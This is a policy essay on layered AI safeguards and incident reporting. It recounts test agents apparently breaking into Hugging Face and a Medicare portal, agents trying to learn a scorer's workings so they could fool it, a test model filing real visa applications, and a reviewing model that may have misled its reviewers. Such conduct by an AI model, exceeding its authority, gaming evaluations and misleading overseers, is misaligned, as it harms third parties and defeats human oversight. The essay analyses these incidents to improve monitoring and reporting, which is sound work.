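At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. Most of these incidents were probably far less serious than the Hugging Face attack. Kwon apologised and said the company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches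 but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Smaller incidents have continued to surface. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

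### One decision that removed several protections

OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the safeguards that protect its released products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It also didn't run the monitors that read its models' chains of thought, though these covered much of its other work. OpenAI calculated afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the standard instructions and software used with ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it in a test of this kind.

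Both figures may make the safeguards look more effective than they were, because OpenAI calculated them after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve its monitors. But they show how a shared cause can affect safeguards that seem separate. The way OpenAI chose to run one test weakened or removed refusals, filters and monitoring.

Dependence on OpenAI and its models also weakened the outside review. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on the questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The reviewers could not run the main research model. They also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily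 on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them, and they had found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

The review was still useful because it corrected the likely motive. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because a company that believed the first explanation might lock away its answers and assume that it had removed the agents' reason to break in.

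### Why the other layers had little hold

Release reviews begin when a developer prepares to let other people use a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the one that led the attack. A government test might have shown that the model was good at hacking. UK AISI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complicated attacks. But neither the company's release process nor the government's tests checked whether OpenAI's own test systems could contain such a model.

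Usage policies bind customers. A customer who used OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face would have violated the company's terms and could have lost their account, but here OpenAI was running the models itself.

Export licences had just as little bearing on the problem. OpenAI was an American company running its own model on chips it already had, and an agent that breaks into an Australian server does not send the model's weights to Australia. Even an order like the one against Anthropic in June, which covered access by foreigners, would have restricted some of OpenAI's staff but not what its agents did.

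That left only the company's own rules, which included the tests. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were so that it could choose the right safeguards. This case corresponds to the one-layer row in the arithmetic above, and with the monitors off, a miss rate of 20% would have been an optimistic estimate.

The victims had some power to act. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its servers, Services Australia could close its portal, and the police can investigate a computer crime. Australia's task force is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. But these responses require the victim to know about the intrusion, and most in the table did not.

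### When one layer weakens another

Testing can create danger, as UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that its cyber safeguards were off, as they were in the company's own incidents. With more government testing, powerful models will run without safeguards more often, which will increase the danger unless the testers' security also improves.

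The June order may also have made developers less willing to be frank with testers. A company that tells officials about a weakness in its safeguards now has to consider that the government might use the information to shut the model down. Waiting until it has repaired the weakness is safer for the company, but officials then learn about the most serious problems last.

It is hard to tell whether companies have concealed problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing incidents since June, which is evidence against concealment, but most of those incidents affected outsiders, who might have found out anyway. Whether a developer reports weaknesses that only it knows about is a better test of candour, but outsiders cannot see how many of those go unreported. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to conceal failures, because a detailed public account helps anyone suing over them.

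Chip controls may weaken the other layers by encouraging foreign developers to publish their model weights. A company needs many chips to serve millions of customers from its own data centres. If it cannot get them, it can publish the weights and let others supply the hardware. The developer gains users and influence, but nobody can then withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it. Chip shortages are probably not the main reason Chinese developers publish weights, since doing so also helps them compete with better-known American products.

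Restrictions on American models make foreign ones more attractive. The National Law Review advises businesses to treat legal restrictions on a model as seriously as its abilities, and notes that Chinese open-weight models are cheaper and have no American "off switch". But the June order cannot explain most of their popularity, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had been growing rapidly since January 2025.

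### Reporting incidents to somebody who can act

Incident reporting is the simplest way to link the layers. If a developer told a central body about an escape, that body could warn other developers, ask government testers to look for the same behaviour and help victims repair their systems.

The summer of 2026 is good evidence that this works. Anthropic started its own search within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and a day later it had found three break-ins that it had missed for up to three months. If OpenAI had recognised the warning signs it saw in late May and passed them on, Anthropic might have checked its test systems two months earlier, although the April break-in had already happened by then.

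In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Under Secretary of War Emil Michael in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. Michael wrote the memo supporting the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is still fighting in court. A company in such a dispute might reasonably hesitate to report its most serious incidents to an official on the opposing side.

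Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several competing bills in Congress. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow down or shut off a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would apparently not have covered the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare and Anthropic break-ins.

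Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic has drafted. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a listed kind. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The evaluators' duty is a useful link because the warning would no longer depend on the developer. But the standard for stopping a model is very high. None of the harm disclosed in 2026 came close to it, and a court would have to decide how much worse the next incident might be. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making it hard for officials to repeat the June order.

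The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have developers give the NSA access to a model before releasing it. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill would give government testers a power over release that they now lack, but they might never see a model used only inside the company. That would depend largely on whether "deployment" in the bill covers internal use.

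### What a deadline would have changed in Australia

OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and then at least 29 more to report it. A rule requiring notice within 15 days of discovery would have cut the total from 83 days to about 69, and a 72-hour rule to 57. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, because they depended on whether OpenAI was watching its agents.

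Monitoring and reporting therefore need to go together. OpenAI says it now monitors in real time how its models use the internet during training. It told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Kwon said the earlier delay occurred because OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. That is understandable, but a victim needs to know which system is exposed long before anyone knows why an agent attacked it. A sensible rule would require an immediate short warning to the victim and a fuller report later. Governments also need a better way to receive the warning than a public inbox that staff check once a day.

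Developers' reports will not cover everything. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that includes open-weight models and the agents people build with them. Victims, hosting companies and security researchers would have to supply much of that information, because the developer of a downloaded model usually cannot see what it is doing. These reports would come too late to prevent the first attack, but they could help others prepare for later ones.

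### A two-layer early-warning system

The most detailed proposal for linking the layers comes from Mehta, who presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. It borrows from banking. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. Mehta thinks AI governance has the same gap, and that nobody has made sure warnings lead to action.

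The first part of the system would handle warnings. Company staff, outside researchers and government testers would send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort them by severity and pass them to specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan prepared in advance. The coordinator would also look for patterns, such as the same kind of jailbreak working on two companies' models within a short period.

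The second part sets precautions according to three scores, which would determine things like how strictly a company isolates a model and how often outsiders audit it. One score estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

potential harm = training compute × autonomy × reach

The autonomy and reach scores each run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. Another score adds up the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 100, while the same hours through the public interface count as 20 if the testers are equally independent. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

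The access weights are a good idea, because they would show when a long list of outside tests rested on very little access. The reach score is more of a problem, because a developer can set it too low by mistake. Suppose a model has a training-compute value of 100 and an autonomy of 0.9. If its developer believes that it is almost completely isolated and sets its reach at 0.01, its potential harm score is 0.9. If its agents can actually get onto the internet and its reach is 0.5, the score should be 45, fifty times higher. Mehta proposes a minimum reach for very capable models and a new calculation whenever the reach changes. But the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests in July did not realise that their agents' reach had changed. The minimum would therefore have to be high enough to allow for a failure that the developer has not noticed.

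Nobody has tried the system. Mehta describes it as a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and admits that companies might manipulate the scores or that precise numbers might give false reassurance. Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports to coerce companies or punish those it dislikes. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials use the data and review by the courts.

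That danger is greater because Mehta suggests that, in the United States, BIS receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither can demand reports, and BIS is part of the department that sent Anthropic the June order. Putting BIS in charge would give the coordinator real authority, but companies would be reporting weaknesses directly to the officials best able to switch off their products.

In aviation, one agency collects safety reports and another punishes pilots. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could let developers admit near misses to a body with no power over their products. That body would remove identifying details and warn everyone else. A developer whose agent had broken into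 a government portal would still have to immediately tell the agency that ran the portal, because victims could not wait for a general warning.
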